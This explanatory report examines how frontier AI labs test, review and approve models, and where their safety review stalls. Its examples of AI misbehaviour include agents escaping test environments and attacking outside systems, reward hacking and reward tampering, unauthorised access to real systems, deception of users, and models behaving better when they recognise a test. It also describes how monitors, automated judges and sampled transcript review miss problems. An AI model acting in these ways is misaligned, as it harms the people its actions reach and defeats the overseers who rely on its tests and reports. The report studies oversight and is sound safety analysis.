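# Organisational bottlenecks in AI safety review and evaluation at frontier labs

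## How frontier models are tested and approved for release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before a developer releases one, its staff check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also try to defeat the model's protections, interpret the results and report them to the people who decide whether to release it. This sequence of testing, interpretation, mitigation and approval is called the safety review pipeline. Each step needs something from another team (a copy of the model, computing time, an answer), so the pipeline can stall or lose work even when every test is sound.

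Developers wrote most of the rules, which they publish in frontier safety policies that link dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that also tests models for developers, counts twelve companies with one. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or make a special decision. Legislators have since added legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

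### From training run to test results

Developers first have to identify which models need testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual triggers among its member developers in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Some developers set a threshold of training compute, below which a model skips the full assessment unless it specialises in a risky area, such as biological sequence data. Research and assessment teams often review planned training runs together to identify those likely to bring a jump in ability. Some developers also track scores on easy-to-run benchmarks during training to catch unexpected jumps. Assessors depend on researchers to tell them when a training plan changes, because researchers know first.

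OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of two thresholds in its policy. It then ran further evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. The process from first suspicion to such a conclusion runs roughly as follows.

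The training team hands the testers a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in training. The testers also need enough compute and reliable access. An early checkpoint gives them more time, but it may differ from the model the public gets. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, worked on its older model GPT-4o for several months before launch. They had checkpoints from different stages of training, with safety measures at different stages of completion. Somebody then has to judge which findings still hold for the final version.

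The three main kinds of capability evaluation differ greatly in the time and money they require. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer has already judged safe. It takes days and is often enough when the new model is only slightly more capable. A "bottleneck assessment" tests for a particular skill that experts think is a bottleneck for attackers, such as laboratory technique. For a model close to a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum estimates that this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, and longer if the first findings need follow-up. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a core sequence of steps from an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. The Forum considers these simulations too expensive to run on every model.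 Its example benchmarks come from an earlier generation of models, so its time ranges are better read as a baseline than as measurements of 2026 practice.

Red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses, can run alongside other tests. Developers may hire specialists when their own staff lack the expertise. Red-teamers also attack the safeguards, which are the filters, access limits and monitoring that reduce the risk from a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find a way round the protections) and controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers. It also sets a goal for the company's own red-teamers to become better at finding such loopholes than all the bounty hunters combined. Safeguard testers need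 a working safeguard before they can start, preferably in the form the product will use, so much of their work comes late in the sequence and is affected by any earlier delay.

Interpreting the results is a separate job. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, that it refused the question, that it deliberately underperformed or that the testers prompted it badly. High scores can also be inconclusive. OpenAI uses some evaluations to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but does not treat a high score on them as proof that it has. The company treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has classified models as above a threshold only because it could not show that they were below it. The specialists who make this judgement need the raw results and an account of how the testers got them. They then pass on an argument about how much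 risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

### Who reviews and who decides

At OpenAI, that argument goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders from several parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Its advice can range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protection, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. The leadership therefore holds the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to make a given decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that the advisory group and the committee "may" review and oversee its determinations, which leaves open how many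 reach them.

These arrangements kept changing through 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now lead on separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these leads all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides disagree about whether there is still a single team overseeing these subjects.

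At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. The officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approves the relevant development and deployment decisions. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report on its models as a group. Subject experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. Both bodies must give explicit approval only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models already create much of the danger. These rules date from a February 2026 rewrite of the policy, which Anthropic last revised in July.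 The officer also oversees whether the work gets sufficient resources, and so has some responsibility for the reviewers' capacity.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework, which uses "Critical Capability Levels" as thresholds. In December 2025 METR found that the framework included conditions for halting deployment and development, as well as accountability provisions. This finding is evidence of what the company has promised, but it does not establish which body inside Google DeepMind had the final say in late 2026.

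The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build models, and that some also separate the assessors from the people who make the final decision. This separation is meant to let testers report bad news without being responsible for the project's schedule, but it adds a handover at which a caveat can be left out of a summary.

Once leadership approves a release, staff finish the system card, the public report on a model's tests and safeguards. Its writers need final results from all the teams involved in earlier stages. After release, monitoring teams take over. OpenAI describes automated detection, human review and investigation of suspicious use, with an incident plan for any problems found. Monitoring teams should report their findings to the evaluators, because real users will try things that no tester thought of.

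### Why testing starts before internal use

A model can cause harm before release. Spies can steal it, and a model that acts autonomously can do damage from inside the company's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Release used to be the natural deadline for testing and approval because a model that outsiders couldn't reach seemed unlikely to hurt them. That reasoning still holds for some risks, such as a lone amateur who wants help with a weapon and needs access to the product to get it.

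Anthropic warns that models used heavily within an AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate the training of their successors, and even the evidence that staff use to judge safety. Its policy therefore covers some models that it has deployed only internally. Once Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The model may already be in use when the analysis appears.

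OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research in isolated environments to internal deployment to employees, and another before external deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. They paused access and built new evaluations from what they had seen. This experience supports the change to staged reviews. Testing before internal use is necessary, but it will miss some failures, so monitoring internal use is also part of the testing.

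For a model like Astra, the obligations begin even earlier. At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI was still working on the framework for this. Each new gate is a sensible precaution, but it also adds work for the same evaluators and reviewers, who used to face one large deadline per model and now face several.

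### Bottlenecks and their symptoms

A bottleneck is the stage whose capacity limits the output of the whole pipeline. Suppose a company's evaluators can finish four models a month, its safeguard testers three and its reviewing group two. The pipeline clears two models a month. If the company hires more evaluators, it still clears two, and more evaluated models wait for the later stages.

A queue is the most visible symptom of a bottleneck because people can count the days that work spends waiting. People may also shorten the work to meet a deadline, by running fewer trials or giving experts two days with the results instead of the planned five. Work can even be left undone without anyone deciding to drop it, for example because two teams each expected the other to run a follow-up test, or because nobody raised a question again after the checkpoint changed.

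A shortage usually delays the launch if the date can move and reduces testing if it cannot. Suppose a set of tests needs ten working days and launch is fifteen days away, but the checkpoint arrives eight days late, leaving seven. If the date can move, launch slips by three days and everyone sees the delay. If it cannot, the testers have to cut three days of work. The model then ships on time, and a manager who tracks only launch dates sees a fast, healthy process, even though the bottleneck is just as bad and has left evidence missing.

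In 2024 Anthropic put the quality of its tests ahead of a deadline. It finished a round of evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval that its policy then allowed. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that the extra days let the teams draw out more of the model's abilities and produce better results. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. But its review also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The log does not give the reason, which could have been lack of time, an oversight or a deliberate choice.

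Testing can be short for reasons other than a bottleneck. A developer may have good reason to run only quick benchmarks on a model that barely improves on the last one. It may also put strong safeguards in place early and continue testing during a limited release, an option the Frontier Model Forum describes. The important questions are how much of the planned work was left unfinished and whether someone with the authority to accept that gap did so. Some developers write down their methods and scoring rules in advance, which makes it possible to compare the planned work with the finished work. The Forum cautions that this does not always suit such a young science, because testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it.

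### What outsiders can know

Most of the detail comes from the companies themselves. Their reports are good evidence of which rules exist and which tests staff completed, but much weaker evidence of work that staff planned but never did. Companies also choose what to leave out, though Anthropic commits to disclosing the existence of each redaction and to giving the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. The Forum's ranges and Anthropic's three days are useful but limited evidence of how long reviews take, and neither measures how long finished results waited for a decision.

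Leaks and press reports can reveal what companies omit, but they overrepresent conflict because people rarely leak news of an uneventful review. Sources may also have a grievance against management. The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows how much can depend on one word. Constantin published the account of the team's disbanding without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's denial the next day and admitted the mistake. Former staff can explain how a process worked in practice and which rules people ignored. However, they are a self-selected group, their knowledge becomes outdated after they leave, and confidentiality agreements may restrict what they can say.

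Outside evaluators, organisations other than the developer that test its models, have better access than journalists and less of a stake than employees, but they work on terms the developer has agreed to. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted four of them, including Apollo Research, as "embedded assessors". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in the same article that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such work exist yet. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi,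 quotes Apollo's terms on publication: it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose a refusal. These limits may be tolerable in a study of model behaviour, but they are serious in a study of overloaded reviewers, because evidence of overload is more likely to appear in chat messages than in test results.

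Court records may eventually fill some of this gap, since a court can compel a company to produce documents and its staff to testify under oath. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are so far only one party's allegations. Even a full court file would be a skewed sample, because lawyers look for documents that bear on liability and have little reason to request records of reviews that went well.

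## Review capacity, queues and backlogs

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why giving the same reviewers a new gate to handle can increase delay far more than it increases work. The added delay depends on utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up, and rises steeply even before reviewers are fully booked.

### Why waits grow before reviewers are fully busy

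Suppose a reviewer spends an average of two working days on each review. The reviewer may be idle on a quiet Monday but cannot save those hours for the following week, when three items arrive at once, so only spare time after a burst helps to clear it. At 80 per cent utilisation, the reviewer has one spare day in five, so five unexpected reviews, or ten days of work, take about 50 working days to clear while other items keep arriving. At 95 per cent, the reviewer has one spare day in twenty, and the same extra work takes about 200 working days.

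In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait in such a queue:

wait = [u/(1 − u)] × [(cₐ² + cₛ²)/2] × mean review time

Here u is utilisation as a fraction. The irregularity of arrivals, cₐ, is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap, and cₛ is the same measure for the length of reviews. Both are zero if items arrive at even intervals and every review takes the same time. Setting both to 1 is a common assumption for items that arrive at random and vary widely in difficulty, and it makes the middle bracket equal to 1. At 80 per cent utilisation, an item that needs a two-day review then waits 0.8/0.2 × 2, or eight, working days before anyone opens it.

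Under Little's law, which the American operations researcher John Little proved in the same year, the average number of open items equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends waiting and under review. At 80 per cent utilisation, 0.4 items arrive per working day and each takes ten days to clear, so the reviewer has four open items on average. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

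| Utilisation | New items per 20 working days | Average wait | Wait plus review | Items in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2 days | 4 days | 1 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 days | 10 days | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 days | 20 days | 9 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 38 days | 40 days | 19 |

When a reviewer's utilisation rises from 80 to 95 per cent, their workload grows by less than a fifth, but each item takes four times as long to come back. Longer reviews have a similar effect. If a new checklist raises the average review from 2 days to 2.2 while eight items still arrive every 20 days, utilisation rises from 80 to 88 per cent and the average wait doubles to about 16 days.

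At 100 per cent the formula divides by zero. Above that point the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts, so the queue has no stable average. A reviewer who can finish ten items in 20 working days but receives eleven falls one item further behind every 20 days. After 240 working days, roughly a year, twelve extra items are waiting and would take 24 working days to clear even if nothing else arrived.

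Some staff at AI companies already receive far more material than they could read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examined the company's use of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with limited supervision. It found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and it concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for agent output. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week of their agents' output. In engineering and research, it would take 424 hours, which is more than ten 40-hour weeks. It would take 43 hours in finance and accounting, and 26 in the group that covers legal, policy and trust work.

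Those estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and leave no time to think about the text. They cover agent output of every kind, most of which nobody needs to read in full, so they do not measure the load on safety reviewers. They do show how far machine-produced material can outgrow people's capacity to read it. Because people respond by reading selectively, a load of ten times a person's capacity may never appear as a queue.

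### Bunched releases

The table assumes that work arrives at random. Model releases are likely to cause worse queues than random arrivals would, because a single new model can need biology, cybersecurity and safeguard reviews in the same fortnight.

A reviewer who spends exactly two days on every item and receives one every two and a half days is 80 per cent utilised, and no item waits. If the same items arrive five at a time, every twelve and a half days, utilisation is still 80 per cent, but the first item in each batch waits zero days, the last waits eight, and the average wait is four. Waits are longer still if review times also vary. In Kingman's formula, raising cₐ from 1 to 2 with everything else as before lengthens the average wait at 80 per cent utilisation from 8 days to 20, which is longer than the wait at 90 per cent utilisation with ordinary random arrivals.

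A developer can shorten waits for review without hiring anyone by spreading out the work. Early notice of training plans helps, because reviewers who know that two large models will finish in the same week can ask one team to reschedule. Quarterly averages would not show that reviews are falling at the same time.

### Where the formulas fit poorly

Kingman's approximation describes one reviewer who handles items one at a time under conditions that stay stable for a long time. A frontier lab releases only a few major models a year and keeps changing its process, so its average wait may never stabilise. The table therefore shows roughly how waits grow, but it predicts individual waits poorly.

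Reviews vary much more than items on a production line, and one difficult case can delay every review behind it. Managers can move urgent reviews to the front of the queue, but the others then wait longer.

Waiting times also depend on how many people can do the work. If five interchangeable reviewers shared one queue at 80 per cent utilisation, a two-day review would wait about one day on average, because all five would rarely be stuck at once. Five specialists who cannot cover for each other are five separate queues, each with the eight-day wait. When several teams rely on the same expert, each team may appear half idle while the one person who can interpret a virology result has more requests than they have time for.

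Perhaps the largest difference between safety review and a production line is that people can cut a review short to meet a launch deadline. When they do, the queue stays short and recorded utilisation never passes 100 per cent. A short queue is therefore weak evidence of enough review capacity, though a long one is still good evidence of a shortage.

Under Little's law, the average review time is the number of open reviews divided by the number closed per week. This holds for any number of reviewers, any order of work and any mix of difficulty, as long as reviews are closed about as fast as they arrive over the period. A team with 30 open reviews that closes five a week takes six weeks on average to complete a review, even if its members remember otherwise. These two counts are enough to check a claim that reviews are quick, but not to check whether they are thorough.

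### Working on the stage that limits output

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist turned management writer, based the theory of constraints on the observation that one stage usually limits the output of a whole system. He popularised it in *The Goal* (1984), a novel about a failing factory. An hour gained at the bottleneck gives the whole factory an extra hour of production, but speeding up any other stage doesn't increase output.

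Goldratt advises managers first to find the constraint and get as much as possible from it as it stands. If the constraint is a group of biologists who interpret test results, colleagues could check submissions for missing data beforehand and take over formatting reports. The other stages then work at the pace of the constraint. The manager pays for more capacity only after these steps, then looks for the constraint again, because it has probably moved.

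Holding the other stages back is the hardest part to accept, because it leaves people or machines idle. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in sessions with its model Claude waiting for human input. Hochstein noticed that the company's study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. By Goldratt's reasoning, it does not matter as long as people always have something useful to review, and starting more agents would only lengthen the queue for the reviewers' attention.

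The theory works best where the constraint stays the same long enough for managers to find it. In a research organisation, the constraint may be computing time one week and a cybersecurity expert's time the next. Managers who reorganise around last month's bottleneck can easily improve a stage that no longer limits the work.

### Anthropic's backlog of training environments

The most detailed public account of a review backlog at a frontier lab concerns training material rather than pre-release testing. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, each of which contains a task, such as a programming problem, and a way of scoring the model's attempts. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Some environments are broken, and a few reward a model only if it cheats. Anthropic reviews its environments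 to find these faults before they affect the model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company's review of training environments fell behind. Anthropic had been building monitoring tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7. Staff had not detected that model's tendency to reward-hack until late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the system could vet them. A person also had to judge each environment that the system flagged, and faults began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them.

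Failing to catch a fault early can waste training time. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was adding notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every environment and reward must now follow. The people who had built the environments used the time to test and repair them. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process and required each repaired environment to pass certification again before it could enter another training run.

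Reviewers clear a backlog faster during a freeze than while new work keeps arriving. If 40 items are waiting and reviewers can clear ten a week, they need four weeks with no new arrivals, but 40 weeks if nine new ones arrive every week. After a freeze, the backlog returns once production resumes at its old rate, unless something has changed in the meantime. The specification is the more lasting part of the remedy, because uniform environments should take less time to review and cause fewer surprises. Testing by the owners should reduce the number that need a reviewer's judgement. Anthropic has not published how many environments it handles, how many people review them or how long flagged ones waited before and after April, so outsiders cannot tell how much the waits improved.

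During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. These environments were already in use for training, whereas in a textbook queue an item waits until someone has checked it. The harm from a backlog depends heavily on whether unreviewed work has to wait. A shortage of reviewers delays work that cannot proceed without review, but where work can proceed anyway, the shortage reduces safety and is much less visible.

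Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model and automatically pause the activity if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. An overloaded team would cause more pauses, which managers are likely to notice, but it would also face more pressure to close alerts quickly.

In some cases, human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Overload could explain this, since dismissing a flag is the fastest way to deal with it. But reviewers with plenty of time might do the same if most earlier flags had been false alarms, or if nobody had told them what evidence they needed to dismiss one. Anthropic doesn't give the cause or the number of cases. It is tightening the criteria for dismissal and expects to work with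 environment owners to make the flags more precise, which fits the last two explanations better than overload.

To find out what flawed training environments do to a model, Anthropic researchers trained one on 80 real environments that a model had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other simulated systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree. This is strong evidence that training heavily on flawed environments is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a few flawed environments scattered among many good ones, which is what a review backlog normally produces.

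The backlog was only one reason for the freeze. Anthropic had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded a model based on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company avoids this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes one such error that affected three models. Anthropic reported that this error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function. Redwood praised the company for disclosing the problem but treated its recurrence as a failure of process. That criticism is fair. Anthropic traced the leak to misconfigured software in a codebase that had become messy over time, so it used the freeze partly to fix poor engineering that extra review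 capacity would not have prevented.

Human review became a bottleneck again in August. Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models after several of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems. Most training had resumed by the end of the month, but some high-risk environments were still being kept out of training until someone could review them by hand.

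### Moving people to the bottleneck

The quickest way for a company to get more reviewers is to reassign staff from other teams. Anthropic reassigned staff on a large scale in April, the same month as the freeze, but to address a different problem. Early that month, its security team began a company-wide drive to strengthen defences against outside attackers and the company's own models. Axios reported the reassignment alongside the August pauses, so readers could easily mistake it for a response to the summer's incidents.

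Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers from pre-training and reinforcement learning also took turns on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they were. Still, tying the return to finished work is better than tying it to a date, because people with a fixed return date leave even if the backlog remains.

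Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the classic objection to adding staff to late work in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers need training, and the people who can train them are already behind. The number of possible one-to-one conversations also grows faster than the team, from 6 among four people to 28 among eight.

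A review team might have four experienced reviewers who together finish eight reviews a week. Four newcomers join, and for the first month each takes up half of one experienced reviewer's time while finishing half a review a week. The team's output drops from eight to six, and after four weeks it is eight reviews further behind than it would have been without them. If the newcomers then reach one and a half reviews a week each, output rises to 14 and the team makes up the lost ground during the sixth week. Adding them three months before a release is therefore a good decision, but adding them three weeks before worsens the shortage when review capacity matters most.

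Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies unevenly to safety work. It applies most strongly where tasks depend on each other or on knowledge that takes years to acquire, as when a biologist has to decide what an ambiguous result means. Checking hundreds of training environments against a written specification is easier to divide among more people. So was much of the April security drive, which included removing unnecessary access to sensitive systems and retiring old infrastructure. The engineers already knew the company's software, and they stayed long enough to make up for the time spent training them. The drive is therefore evidence that reassignment can work under favourable conditions, but it does not show that product engineers could take over judging dangerous-capability results at short notice.

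Anthropic acknowledges that the work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, which is where the incidents it disclosed in July occurred. Goldratt's first step is to find the constraint, and 150 engineers cannot fix a weakness that nobody has identified.

A company can add staff, and it can also slow the arrival of new work. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that investment in preventing risks was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from that month to January and announced that more than 100 further employees would move to safety and security projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dozens had already moved, mainly from reinforcement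 learning, pre-training and the teams that run the models.

Moving people out of model development has an advantage over hiring, because each move leaves one fewer person producing work that needs review and may add a reviewer. The new group also includes senior technical leaders, who should need less training than most. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). This resembles the April exit criteria, except that the company's leadership judges whether progress is satisfactory. The newcomers in the example above also took about six weeks to make up for the time spent training them, so the delay may have to be longer for the new staff to make much difference before model training starts.

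Mathur reported that Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff will not use the model for research aimed at making future systems more capable. The period contains ten working days. When its reviewer is 80 per cent busy, the two-day review in the table also takes ten working days, including the wait. At 90 per cent it takes twenty working days, and the waiting period would end before an average item reached the front of the queue.

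## Automating and triaging reviews

Besides moving staff or slowing new work, a developer can change the review itself so that each item takes less human time. It can automate part of every review with software or a model, or it can triage, sorting items by risk so that people examine some closely and the rest briefly or not at all. Most real schemes combine the two. The human work that remains limits how much automation can help, and triage depends on sorting the items correctly.

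### How much time automation can save

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented an argument about how much a computer gains from extra processors. It applies to any task of which only part gets faster:

speed-up = 1/[(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a review takes ten working days, seven of them spent running tests, collecting results and drafting the report. If software makes that 70 per cent ten times faster, it takes 0.7 days. People still need three days for the rest, so the review takes 3.7 days and is about 2.7 times faster. Even if the software took no time at all, the review would take three days, which is about 3.3 times faster than the original. Once the software is ten times faster, cutting the human part from three days to two saves a whole day, while making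 the software twenty times faster saves only about a third of a day.

The formula gives the time a review takes from start to finish, not the number of reviews a team can handle. If the software runs unattended, each review needs three days of a person's time instead of ten, so the same staff can complete 3.3 times as many. If someone must also spend a day checking the software's output, the review takes 4.7 days and the speed-up falls to 2.1. The extra capacity also disappears if the volume of work to review grows as fast, which is likely when the people producing that work have similar tools.

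### What remains for people

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool for testing how models behave, shows how far this division of labour has gone. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. An "auditor" model then converses with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the surroundings, such as a company's email system. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A "judge" model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception and self-preservation, and Anthropic has people read the most concerning transcripts.

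Anthropic researchers spent more than an afternoon building an experiment by hand, then rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. If an afternoon is four hours, the rebuild was at least 16 times faster. Part of that gain probably came from the researchers already knowing what they wanted to measure.

People still have to design the tests. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, though good at producing variations on one that a person had written. People also have to judge ambiguous results. In some Petri scenarios, models tried to report their simulated employer to outsiders for dumping clean water into the ocean, and reviewers cannot tell from a score alone how much that matters. Anthropic also advises users to check the judge by reading a representative sample of transcripts themselves. Approval is the last human task. A chief executive can read a shorter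 summary, but then relies more heavily on the person or model that wrote it.

### What automated auditors find and miss

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri's results matter beyond Anthropic because OpenAI has cited automation to justify shorter tests. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 frontier models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. This produced 555 transcripts per tested model, or 7,770 in all, many of them tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long. The audits drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic found concerning.

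The judges were not always dependable. Anthropic warns that they can miss subtle misbehaviour and flag harmless conduct. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models milder scores than other judges did, and o4-mini underrated worrying transcripts in general. When one judge scored the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so these particular faults may be gone, but a company that uses its current model to judge its next one still has to check for favouritism.

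Capable models can also recognise a test and behave better than they would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested two remedies: rewritten scenarios and a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together they reduced signs of this awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent, though the researchers could count only cases in which a model wrote that it suspected a test. The rewriting also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models seem to have overlooked them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour can mean that a model did not notice the opportunity.

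In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In audits for reward hacking, this raised the "realism win rate", which measures how hard the audits are to distinguish from real use, from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about older, less realistic audits for reward hacking, but it is little evidence about audits of other behaviours.

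None of these figures gives the share of real problems that an auditor misses, because nobody knows how many problems an ordinary model has. *AuditBench* (2026) avoids this problem by training hidden behaviours into models and then having an investigator agent look for them. It found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce accurate hints about the hidden behaviour but the agent fails to make good use of them. Developers therefore need to test the whole automated process, since good results for each tool do not guarantee a good audit. One weakness of the benchmark is that some models with planted behaviours confess readily, whereas a more capable model that was hiding something might not.

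An auditor also misses problems in transcripts it doesn't receive. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished. If a sample covers one transcript in ten, it has a 90 per cent chance of missing an event that occurs once. Anthropic later ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. It found no cases where a model broke out of the company's own sandbox tooling, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used. It has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts in real time, ends the task and alerts a person.

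### Evidence from code review

Software companies automated review earlier and at greater volume, so they offer better data on what happens to human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main codebase).

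The company reached the target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |

These percentages understate the change, because the number of pull requests was also growing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number without any human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People did not review less in absolute terms, but automation had not freed them to look harder at what remained. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

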